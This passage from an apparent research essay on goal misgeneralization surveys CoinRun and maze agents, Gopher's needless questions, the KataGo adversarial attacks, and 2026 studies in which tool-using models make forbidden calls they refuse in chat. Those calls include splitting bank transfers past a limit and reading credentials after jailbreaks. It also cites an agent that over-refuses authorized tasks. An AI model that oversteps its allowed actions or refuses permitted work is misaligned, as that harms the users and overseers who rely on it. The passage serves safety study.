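A system can also respond correctly to every small change in its training data and still fail when a cue that accompanied the goal in training no longer does. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a model trained on correct labels, which could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. If the engineer made no mistakes on the training data, both rules score perfectly on it.

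A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues makes the ambiguity explicit. An assistant gives each flight the score

θ₁ × price + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. In the two training examples, she chooses a non-stop night flight each time, because all the alternatives have a stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) explain these choices equally well, although they imply that she likes expensive night flights.

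Suppose the assistant has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 8. Alice's weights give scores of −4 and −11, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights give 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight. Small errors in the prices would not prevent this, because the price difference would have to change by more than 6 to alter the assistant's choice. The wrong choice is therefore almost as stable as Alice's own, which would survive a change of up to 7.

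### The CoinRun experiment

In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

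The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Training on varied levels had taught them to deal with new obstacles but not to look for the coin, because running to the right was enough to collect it in all of those levels.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

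Langosco and colleagues next placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. At 2%, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, but that loss was enough to change what most agents learned. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agents found coins anywhere in the level.

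The agents' behaviour is consistent with having learned either to run to the right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which supports the explanation that it had learned to run to the right.

The test also showed that two parts of the system had learned different things. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and fell after the agent had passed through it. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to the estimate. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have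 led to a wrong prediction of where the agent would go.

### Mazes with an ambiguous goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A few exceptions had been enough in CoinRun, so the CoinRun result does not provide a general rule for how much variety training needs.

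In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location was no longer a cue. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but correct behavior if they wanted yellow objects. The training rewards don't determine which goal is correct, so the designers have to decide which one they want before anyone can test for it.

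Other agents generalize differently. Across the 108 maze agents described earlier, Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Training order also mattered. They trained 96 of the agents on one object and then on a second, and these agents continued to favour features of the first object even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features.

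A developer therefore cannot tell which cue an agent follows by looking only at its latest training task. Brown and Young used the agents' whole training history to predict their choices with some success, though only in these simple mazes.

### When more of a good thing stops being useful

In the next group of examples, the best course of action changes because objects become more or less common, while their appearance and meaning stay the same.

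Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Testing reversed this ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

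The detour lowers the agent's return because later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a delay of 100 steps lowers the value of opening a chest by about 10%. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it comes across them more often than it receives rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from.

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the change comes from the agent's own success. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple gives a reward of +1, and colliding with a monster gives −1. If the agent has a shield, the collision instead destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples once the monsters are gone.

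The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them for 200 steps. These agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They did not ignore apples entirely, so their goal was somewhere between the intended one and a constant preference for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a grid without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes. The researchers changed only the episode length between training and testing, so there is no altered starting input for a perturbation set to include.

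In another of their grids, trees grow back more slowly as fewer remain. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that learned while it acted got steadily better at chopping, since at first more chopping always brought more reward. It then cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The best rate of chopping changed even though the reward for each tree stayed the same.

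### The language model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. Every example contained exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer.

The model usually asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", waited for the user to reply "6", and then answered 8. The prompt said the computer would give the value once all the variables were known, so the instruction was clear. But in every example a question came before the answer, and the model's behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question first.

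The inputs "6 + 2" and "x + 2" differ by one character, but a model should answer the first and ask a clarifying question about the second. A certificate that the model's type of response stays the same under one-character edits would count asking a question in both cases as a success, even though "6 + 2" needs no clarification.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. They also cite cases that nobody designed. A skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, and a pneumonia detector gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

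### How far a coin moves in pixels

A calculation suggests that moving a coin across a level is a small enough change to count as a small perturbation. Suppose the agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, in which the coin covers a 5 by 5 square. Assume that the coin's new position does not overlap the old one, that each colour value of the coin differs from the background by 0.5, and that nothing else in the picture changes.

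The move changes 25 pixels where the coin was and 25 where it is now. With three colour values per pixel, 150 values change by 0.5 each, so the ℓ2 length of the change is

√(150 × 0.5²) = √37.5 ≈ 6.1.

The mild camera noise in the previous section had a length of about 5.5, so a ball large enough to include slightly noisier pictures would also include pictures with the coin in a completely different place.

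The length also doesn't measure how far the coin has moved. It is 6.1 whether the coin moves 5 pixels or 50, because the same number of values change. A one-pixel move to the side still has a length of 2.7, although it would rarely affect what the agent should do.

The ℓ∞ norm can separate the two changes in this example, but only if the coin contrasts enough with the background. Here the coin's move has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, while the noise seldom changes any value by more than about 0.25. If the coin differed from the background by only 0.2, moving it would have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 and an ℓ2 length of about 2.4. The move would then be smaller than the noise on both measures, but the agent would still have to go to a different place to collect the coin.

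Now consider an agent that ignores the coin completely and chooses its actions from the positions of walls, enemies and obstacles. Its policy satisfies

π(picture with the coin here) = π(picture with the coin there)

for every pair of coin positions, at any distance and in any norm. It is perfectly stable when the coin moves. An agent that wants the coin cannot satisfy this equation, because it has to jump when the coin is above it and keep running when the coin is further along.

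## New tools and actions

Moving a coin changes where an agent should go, but the agent can still only run and jump. A new *affordance*, such as a payment tool, changes what the agent can do. This makes two of the five conditions harder to meet: the shared interface, because the agent can produce new effects, and the known right answer, because nobody had to decide how the agent should use a tool it did not have.

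### An agent with a fixed list of actions

A conventional reinforcement learning agent cannot use a new action. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, describes networks that estimate the value of each action through a separate output. If a network has outputs for up, down, left and right, and the game then allows jumping, the network computes no value for jumping and the policy never selects it. The old certificate still holds if nothing else has changed, but only because the agent never jumps. Once an engineer adds a fifth output, the policy is a different function and needs a new certificate.

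Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the fixed list by giving the policy a description of every available action. The policy computes a score u(a, s) for each action a in state s and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s, A) = exp(u(a, s)) / Σ exp(u(b, s)),

where the sum runs over all actions b in the available set A. Suppose two tools have scores of 2 and 1, so the agent picks them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If a third tool scores 3, the probabilities become 0.24 and 0.09 for the old tools and 0.67 for the new one. The state looks exactly as it did before, but the agent now usually does something that no earlier test could have included.

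Researchers tested whether an agent could use new tools in a physics puzzle with 2,111 tools, which the agent places to guide a ball to a target. Each tool's description came from recordings of how a test ball moved when it hit the tool. The agent trained with some of the tools, then used others without further training. Its success fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones. Performance dropped more with fans and conveyor belts when training had included neither, but the agent still solved a reasonable share of those puzzles. These results support treating a new tool as a perturbation of a familiar one.

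Another result from the same experiments counts against this. A simpler agent chose one of its training tools, then replaced it with the new tool whose description was most similar. It did well in training but badly with new tools, because similar descriptions did not mean equal usefulness for the task. The gradual decline is also an average, so it does not limit how badly the agent might use a particular tool that is close to a familiar one.

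An agent can also learn what an action does by trying it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) tests such an agent on unseen and larger sets of actions. Trial and error is reasonable in a simulated room, where a wrong move does little harm, but an office assistant cannot safely learn what a payment tool does by making payments.

### A tool that arrives as text

To give a language model a new tool, the developer adds the tool's name, description and arguments to the prompt, so the change to the input is finite. For example, a 300-character description of a refund tool adds 300 characters. The model calls the tool by writing text in a set format, which other software executes, so each new tool can be called with the model's existing vocabulary.

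This suggests that the new tool can be read as a large but bounded perturbation. The designers' rules can also stay the same. If an assistant should refuse to help someone steal patient records when it can only write text, it should also refuse when it can open the records itself. A developer could in principle seek a guarantee that the assistant obeys this rule for every tool description up to a certain length.

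On the other reading, the added text matters less than the changes in what the model's outputs do and which responses are right. Once the company connects the refund tool, a line that orders a refund moves money instead of being only text. An output's effects can change even when the input doesn't. Suppose the company makes an email tool send messages immediately instead of saving drafts for an employee to check, but leaves the tool's description the same. The model receives the same prompt and writes the same message, but nobody catches its mistakes before the message is sent. The right response to an ordinary request can also change. When a customer asks for a refund, the model should now issue one if the order qualifies, rather than refer the customer to a human colleague as before.

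The first reading works for prohibitions that the designers can state without mentioning a particular tool, and it suggests a useful test in which the same request is made with and without tools. But it does not extend an existing certificate, because a proof about text does not cover tool calls. The second reading is more accurate for ordinary uses of the tool, because the designers have to decide what correct use is before anyone can certify it.

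### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test on five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. A program marked a call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected health data or filled in an approval field with "skip_approval". The table gives the results for 384 harmful requests per model, without the extra pressure.

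| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen refused 289 of the requests in chat but made an unsafe call on 150 of those when it had tools. Command R looks much safer mainly because it rarely used its tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions lowered the figure in the last column to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen.

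The tool and chat versions differed in wording as well as in tool access, because only the tool prompts named specific tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to tool access alone.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested models in chat and with a bank transfer tool, keeping the prompts and rules the same. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral 7B did so in 0% to 76% of cases. Mistral also broke the rules in 2% to 18% of chat replies for three kinds of request, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in chat.

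In one example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000. With the tool, it sent two transfers of $1,000, but in a version of the environment that blocked forbidden transfers, it tried to send the full $2,000 at once. Its first action should have been the same in both versions, because the prompt was the same and the researchers had turned off random sampling. Something else may therefore have differed between the versions, which makes the study's comparison of attempted and completed violations hard to interpret.

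Larger commercial models showed the same pattern in early 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with requests for forbidden data. Most of the requests used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of trials and the others in 21% to 33%. Claude made no calls in 74% of trials, which accounts for most of its lead. In trials with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time.

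In 219 trials, about 5% of the total, the models made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message, even with instructions that stressed safety. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls.

An agent that makes few forbidden calls can also be too cautious to complete permitted tasks. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), the newer model GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of unauthorized tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. If a certificate counted only forbidden calls, an agent that never used its tools would get the best result.

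### How far safety training carries over

If refusals in chat and decisions about tools followed the same learned rule, training one should improve the other. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and a tool that fetches a web page. Each of the 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page. When a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time.

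The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The training data contained no tool calls. After training, the share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 19.6 percentage points to roughly 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, by 54.8 points to roughly 30% for Hermes-3, and by 61.5 points to roughly 28% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests.

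The other four models gave no clear evidence of transfer. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also used the tool less on benign requests. Two models stopped using it on benign requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

The tool in this study could only read pages, so fetching one did no damage by itself. Models could also give harmful answers without using it. Mistral-7B used the tool on 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly from information learned in training. A guarantee that covered only tool calls would have missed most of these answers.

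Safety training can last well when it involves actions from the start. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out important information. One request is to give a patient a larger dose of a diabetes drug, but it doesn't specify the dose. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a figure and entered it in the patient's record.

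Plaut trained four models to act more safely and then trained them again to be more helpful. The share of the safety gain that survived is

(S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_both is the safety score after both rounds, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_safe the score after safety training alone. If these scores were 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0, the share would be 84%, which is the average that Plaut found. After safety training, Qwen asked for the missing dose.

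This is consistent with the failures of refusals to carry over from chat. Plaut's safety training already used tools, and the test tasks were a random half of the same collection, so the experiment measured whether safe behaviour survives further training, not whether it extends to a new kind of tool. Before the extra training, all 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, even though developers had already given safety training to the four that Plaut went on to train. Plaut's result suggests that developers can make safe tool use durable by training on it directly, but models that became safer also became less helpful, even when Plaut trained for safety and helpfulness at once.

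### Wrong goals, flawed rewards and weak understanding

These failures resemble goal misgeneralization because the models use their tools competently for purposes their designers would reject. Shah and colleagues apply the term only when a model behaves well in training but badly after the shift, clearly remains capable, and acts in a way that fits some goal almost perfectly. None of the cases clearly meets all three criteria.

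The first criterion is hard to check because, as with InstructGPT, the developers' feedback may have been wrong. If the developers rewarded agents for finishing tasks and never penalized them for guessing a missing dose, the reward was at fault. If the feedback on tool use was correct but came only from tasks with complete instructions, the same guess could be goal misgeneralization.

The second criterion is easier to apply, because brief extra training can show whether a model has a capability. Mistral-Nemo was probably capable of declining most harmful calls, because training on 160 short examples without any tool calls was enough to make it do so. Qwen 2.5 7B was likewise capable of asking for the missing dose. It is still unclear whether the models that stopped working properly after refusal training had the capability.

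Weak understanding may explain some of the bank transfers that broke the limit. Mistral 7B never broke the limit on plain requests but did so in 57% of cases where it first had to do some arithmetic, so it may have miscalculated. Llama broke the limit on 63% of plain requests, which is harder to explain this way. A goal of completing every transfer would fit that figure better, but such a goal should produce at least as many violations when requests are framed as emergencies, and the rate for those was 12%.

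A mistaken belief can also look like a wrong goal. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's trials, Claude recognized a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the system's access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the calls in that trial, but without them the same calls would have exposed the credentials, even though Claude's stated aim was to respect access controls.

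The third criterion requires a non-trivial goal. Mistral-Nemo fetched the page for 90% of harmful requests and all benign ones. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful action in a request with neutral wording, the model's fetch rate changed by less than three points. This fits a simple habit of opening any address in the prompt, which is hardly a goal. The ToolEmu agents are better candidates. Many scored above 2.5 out of 3 for helpfulness while taking serious risks, so their behaviour fits the goal of finishing the task by any available means. A reward for finished tasks would produce the same behaviour.

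Gupta and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from benign requests. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe. A refusal habit that weakens outside chat would explain these results at least as well as a separate harmful goal.

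### Certifying tool selection over a stated distribution

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) point out in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* that the text describing a tool has no natural perturbation radius. Their method, LLMCert-T, therefore replaces the ball of tools with a probability distribution. The developer states which tools the agent is likely to meet and how often.

The agent starts with a pool of 300 tools. For each request, a search program picks the ten whose descriptions match best, and a language model chooses one of them. Another language model then writes five misleading tools and adds them to the pool. After seeing which tool the agent chose, this second model replaces its five tools with new ones, and the process repeats for ten rounds. A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. The rule for writing new tools is part of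 the stated distribution, so the certificate covers tools written in response to the agent's choices under that rule.

If s of n independent trials succeed, the reported bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where j runs from 0 to s and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. At this value of p, a result as low as s would occur only 5% of the time. With 180 successes in 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.20, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than that.

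This is an upper bound on correct behaviour, so it can prove that an agent is unreliable but not that it is safe. A safety guarantee needs a lower bound, which the same trials can provide and which would be about 0.16 here.

For Llama-3.1 8B, the upper bound was 0.20 both when the added tools were unsuitable but had persuasive labels such as "[official]" and when they were near-copies that crowded out the suitable tool. It was 0.65 for tools that required administrator rights, 0.73 for tools with alarming warnings and 0.75 for tools with a related but different purpose. Yeon and colleagues compare these figures with 77% accuracy on the original pool, but that accuracy is for a single choice, while a trial requires ten correct choices in a row. An agent that chose correctly 85% of the time, independently in each round, would succeed in only about 20% of trials. The fairer comparison is after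 one round, when the persuasive tools lowered the upper bound from 0.81 to 0.50.

The certificate depends heavily on the stated distribution. The bound after ten rounds was 0.39 with one persuasive tool per round instead of five, and 0.09 with ten tools per round. Replacing a search program that compares meanings with one that compares words halved the bound from 0.20 to 0.10. By contrast, doubling the list of persuasive labels moved the bound by only 0.02, and adding 1,000 harmless tools to a different collection lowered it from 0.19 to 0.17.

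The bound for a defended agent also depends on the generator. A search program that removed near-copies raised the bound for crowding from 0.20 to 0.45, but the bound fell to 0.24 when the generator accounted for the defence. A developer who had certified the defended agent against the original generator would have had too high a figure for publishers who knew about the defence.

Some differences between the stated and real distributions still allow a guarantee. Suppose a developer has a lower bound of 70% on an agent's success rate, and 90% of real cases follow the stated distribution, while the rest involve tools that the generator would never write. Even if the agent fails in every unfamiliar case, it succeeds in at least 0.9 × 70% = 63% of cases overall. To use this calculation, the developer has to know how common the unfamiliar cases are. If a company connects a new kind of tool and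 uses it for every request, that share is 100% and the lower bound falls to zero.

Yeon and colleagues suggest a quick check after each update to the pool to measure how much the search results have changed and trigger a new certification if the change is large. This would detect a new tool that displaces a suitable one, but not an email tool that starts sending its drafts, because its description and the search results stay the same.

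LLMCert-T also assesses only the choice of tool. If a customer asks for a refund and the agent picks the refund tool, the trial counts as a success, even if the agent would then refund ten times the price.

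## Other agents that respond to the system

The program that wrote misleading tools for LLMCert-T reacted to the agent's choices, but under a rule the developer had fixed in advance. Customers, rivals and other agents follow no such rule. People may adjust their behaviour by a limited amount when a company deploys a model. An opponent may search all its legal moves for a weakness. A partner may behave differently from the partners in training, whether or not it reacts to the agent.

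### When deploying a model changes its data

If a lender starts to score applicants by how many credit cards they hold, some will close accounts, and the lender's old data will no longer describe its applicants. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the name *performative prediction* for this kind of feedback in 2020. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data after the company deploys that model. The response is *ε-sensitive* if

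W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′, where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between their parameters. A small change to the model can then cause only a small change in the data.

Suppose a program decides how many units θ a factory makes each week. Selling more units lowers the price, which is 12 − 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. Production costs θ²/2, so at a fixed price the most profitable output equals the price. Each week the program chooses the output that would be most profitable at last week's price. If the factory starts with 4 units, the price is 10, so it makes 10 units the next week, which lowers the price to 7. The next outputs are 7 and 8.5, and output eventually settles at 8. If each extra unit lowered the price by 1.2 instead, the outputs would be 4, 7.2, 3.4, 8.0 and 2.4, and the swings would keep getting wider.

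Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if

ε < m/L.

Here m measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best parameters, and L measures how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the data change. If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The gradient then changes by at most Lεd, and the next model by at most Lεd/m. When Lε/m is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together. In the factory example m and L are both 1, so the outputs settle if ε is below 1.

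The model that retraining settles on is *stable*, meaning it is the best choice for the data it produces, but it need not be the best model overall. The factory earns 32 by making 8 units, but it would earn 36 by making 6 and selling them at the higher price of 9. Retraining never leads to 6 units because it holds the price fixed when choosing how many to make.

In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) extend the theory to lenders and others who see only a limited, noisy sample of the new data. After each deployment, their method places a Wasserstein ball around the sample and trains the next model for the worst distribution in that ball. The ball moves with the model and may change size. They prove that retraining still converges to a stable point, and they bound its distance from the best one. The proofs assume ε-sensitivity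 and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally lack.

Sensitivity can also justify a budget for a certificate. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a developer limits each parameter update to a distance of 0.4. The data then move by at most 0.2. For a classifier smoothed with σ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' bound limits the resulting loss of accuracy to about 0.16, provided that people change only their inputs and the correct labels stay the same. The developer still has to justify ε, and past deployments provide evidence only about models the developer has already tried.

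When an environment has a threshold, a small change in an agent's behavior can cause a shift larger than any useful value of ε. In Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping grid, trees hardly grow back once the last one is gone, so an agent that chops only slightly faster can cause a very large change. The learner's own growing skill causes this shift, with no other agent involved.

The lender's model has out-of-date data but not a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues, however, count the tree-chopping agent as a case of goal misgeneralization because it learned to chop as fast as possible instead of sustainably. The label fits best when the agent first becomes able to clear the grid, because it later learns to leave some trees standing.

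### Opponents that win with legal moves

An opponent who wants the system to fail has no reason to keep its response small. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. Other researchers had already trained both robots by *self-play*, in which agents improve by playing against current or earlier versions of each other.

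Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. If the runner's policy is π_v, the blocker's action a in state s leads to the next state according to

T(s, a, π_v(s)),

where T describes the physics of the game. A frozen runner is therefore just another part of the blocker's surroundings, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find its weaknesses. The new blocker needed less than 3% of the runner's training time. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

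To find out why, the researchers always showed the runner a typical starting position for the blocker instead of its actual position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the new blocker but lost 78% against the ordinary one. The new blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way.

A similar attack defeated KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy groups by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers that could only make legal moves. The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

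The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for that territory if the game ended before KataGo had captured those stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

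Another attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. With ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker lost to human amateurs, but a Go expert on the research team learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

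These are mostly capability failures. For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. It was misjudging the position, and nothing suggests that it was skilfully pursuing some other outcome. The runner that fell over wasn't pursuing anything either. The early passes are less clear. They fit a goal of winning under the human custom of removing hopeless stones before counting, but a simple error about the score would produce the same passes.

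### Attempts to defend KataGo

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Soon afterward, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 search steps per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against a defended version that used 4,096 search steps per move.

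In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One of the two trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

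| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for December 2023 come from different attackers, as do the two for the nine-round defence. All the attacks were cyclic except the one that won 91% of its games. In that attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position.

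The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had already faced, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But this did not protect it against all variants of the same attack, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo's developer noted in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, that the attack on the transformer was still cyclic. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

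More recent networks look stronger, but the evidence that they are robust is limited. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. This design reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, the test used recorded games from an existing attacker, whereas Tseng and colleagues' defences failed against newly trained attackers.

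KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. A new attacker might still win even if KataGo plays better on average, because KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack first beat it.

### Why a norm does not describe an opponent

A perturbation set needs an original input to measure from, and a game against an attacker has none. The attacker creates a board position by playing moves, not by altering another position, and the Go program KataGo receives the actual board as its input.

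Distance also doesn't distinguish attackers from ordinary opponents. In Go, each player adds one stone per turn, so a budget of one stone allows the best move, the worst move and the next step of a cyclic attack. A single stone can decide whether a large group survives, which changes the right reply. An opponent may place more than a hundred stones on the board's 361 points over a game, so a budget for the whole game would allow almost any position.

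The same problem occurs with the robots, where the measurements are continuous. Gleave and colleagues tested blockers that moved at random or lay limp. These also looked very different from a normal opponent, but they won less than 1% of games. How unfamiliar an opponent looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage it can do.

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in Go by whether an attacker can cause blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing it takes to train a winning attacker, and how well extra search overcomes a weakness. None of these measures requires a distance. They are useful but don't prove robustness, and a more efficient way to train attackers would lower the second measure even if KataGo stayed the same.

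The rules of Go fix the set of legal moves however good the defending program becomes, so that set meets the condition that it must not grow. The difficulty is using a distance to define a smaller set of opponents that includes the dangerous ones. An alternative is to seek a guarantee over every legal strategy.

### A partner that leads the agent astray

A partner can cause a failure even if it doesn't search for the agent's weaknesses or react to the agent at all. In Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting task, the agent learned to follow an expert partner and later followed an "anti-expert" through the spheres in the wrong order, receiving penalties throughout.

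An anti-expert can take the same path that an expert would take in another episode. Suppose the correct order is red, green, blue and the anti-expert goes to red, blue, green. An expert would take that path in an episode where red, blue, green was correct. Apart from the rewards, the agent's observations could then be identical in the two episodes, so any ball around the observations from the expert's episode would also include those from the anti-expert's. The agent should still follow the expert and leave the anti-expert.

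This is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization among these examples, because the training feedback was correct and the agent followed its partner skilfully. If the agent were certified to keep following its partner despite small errors in its observations, it would fail in this way more reliably.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

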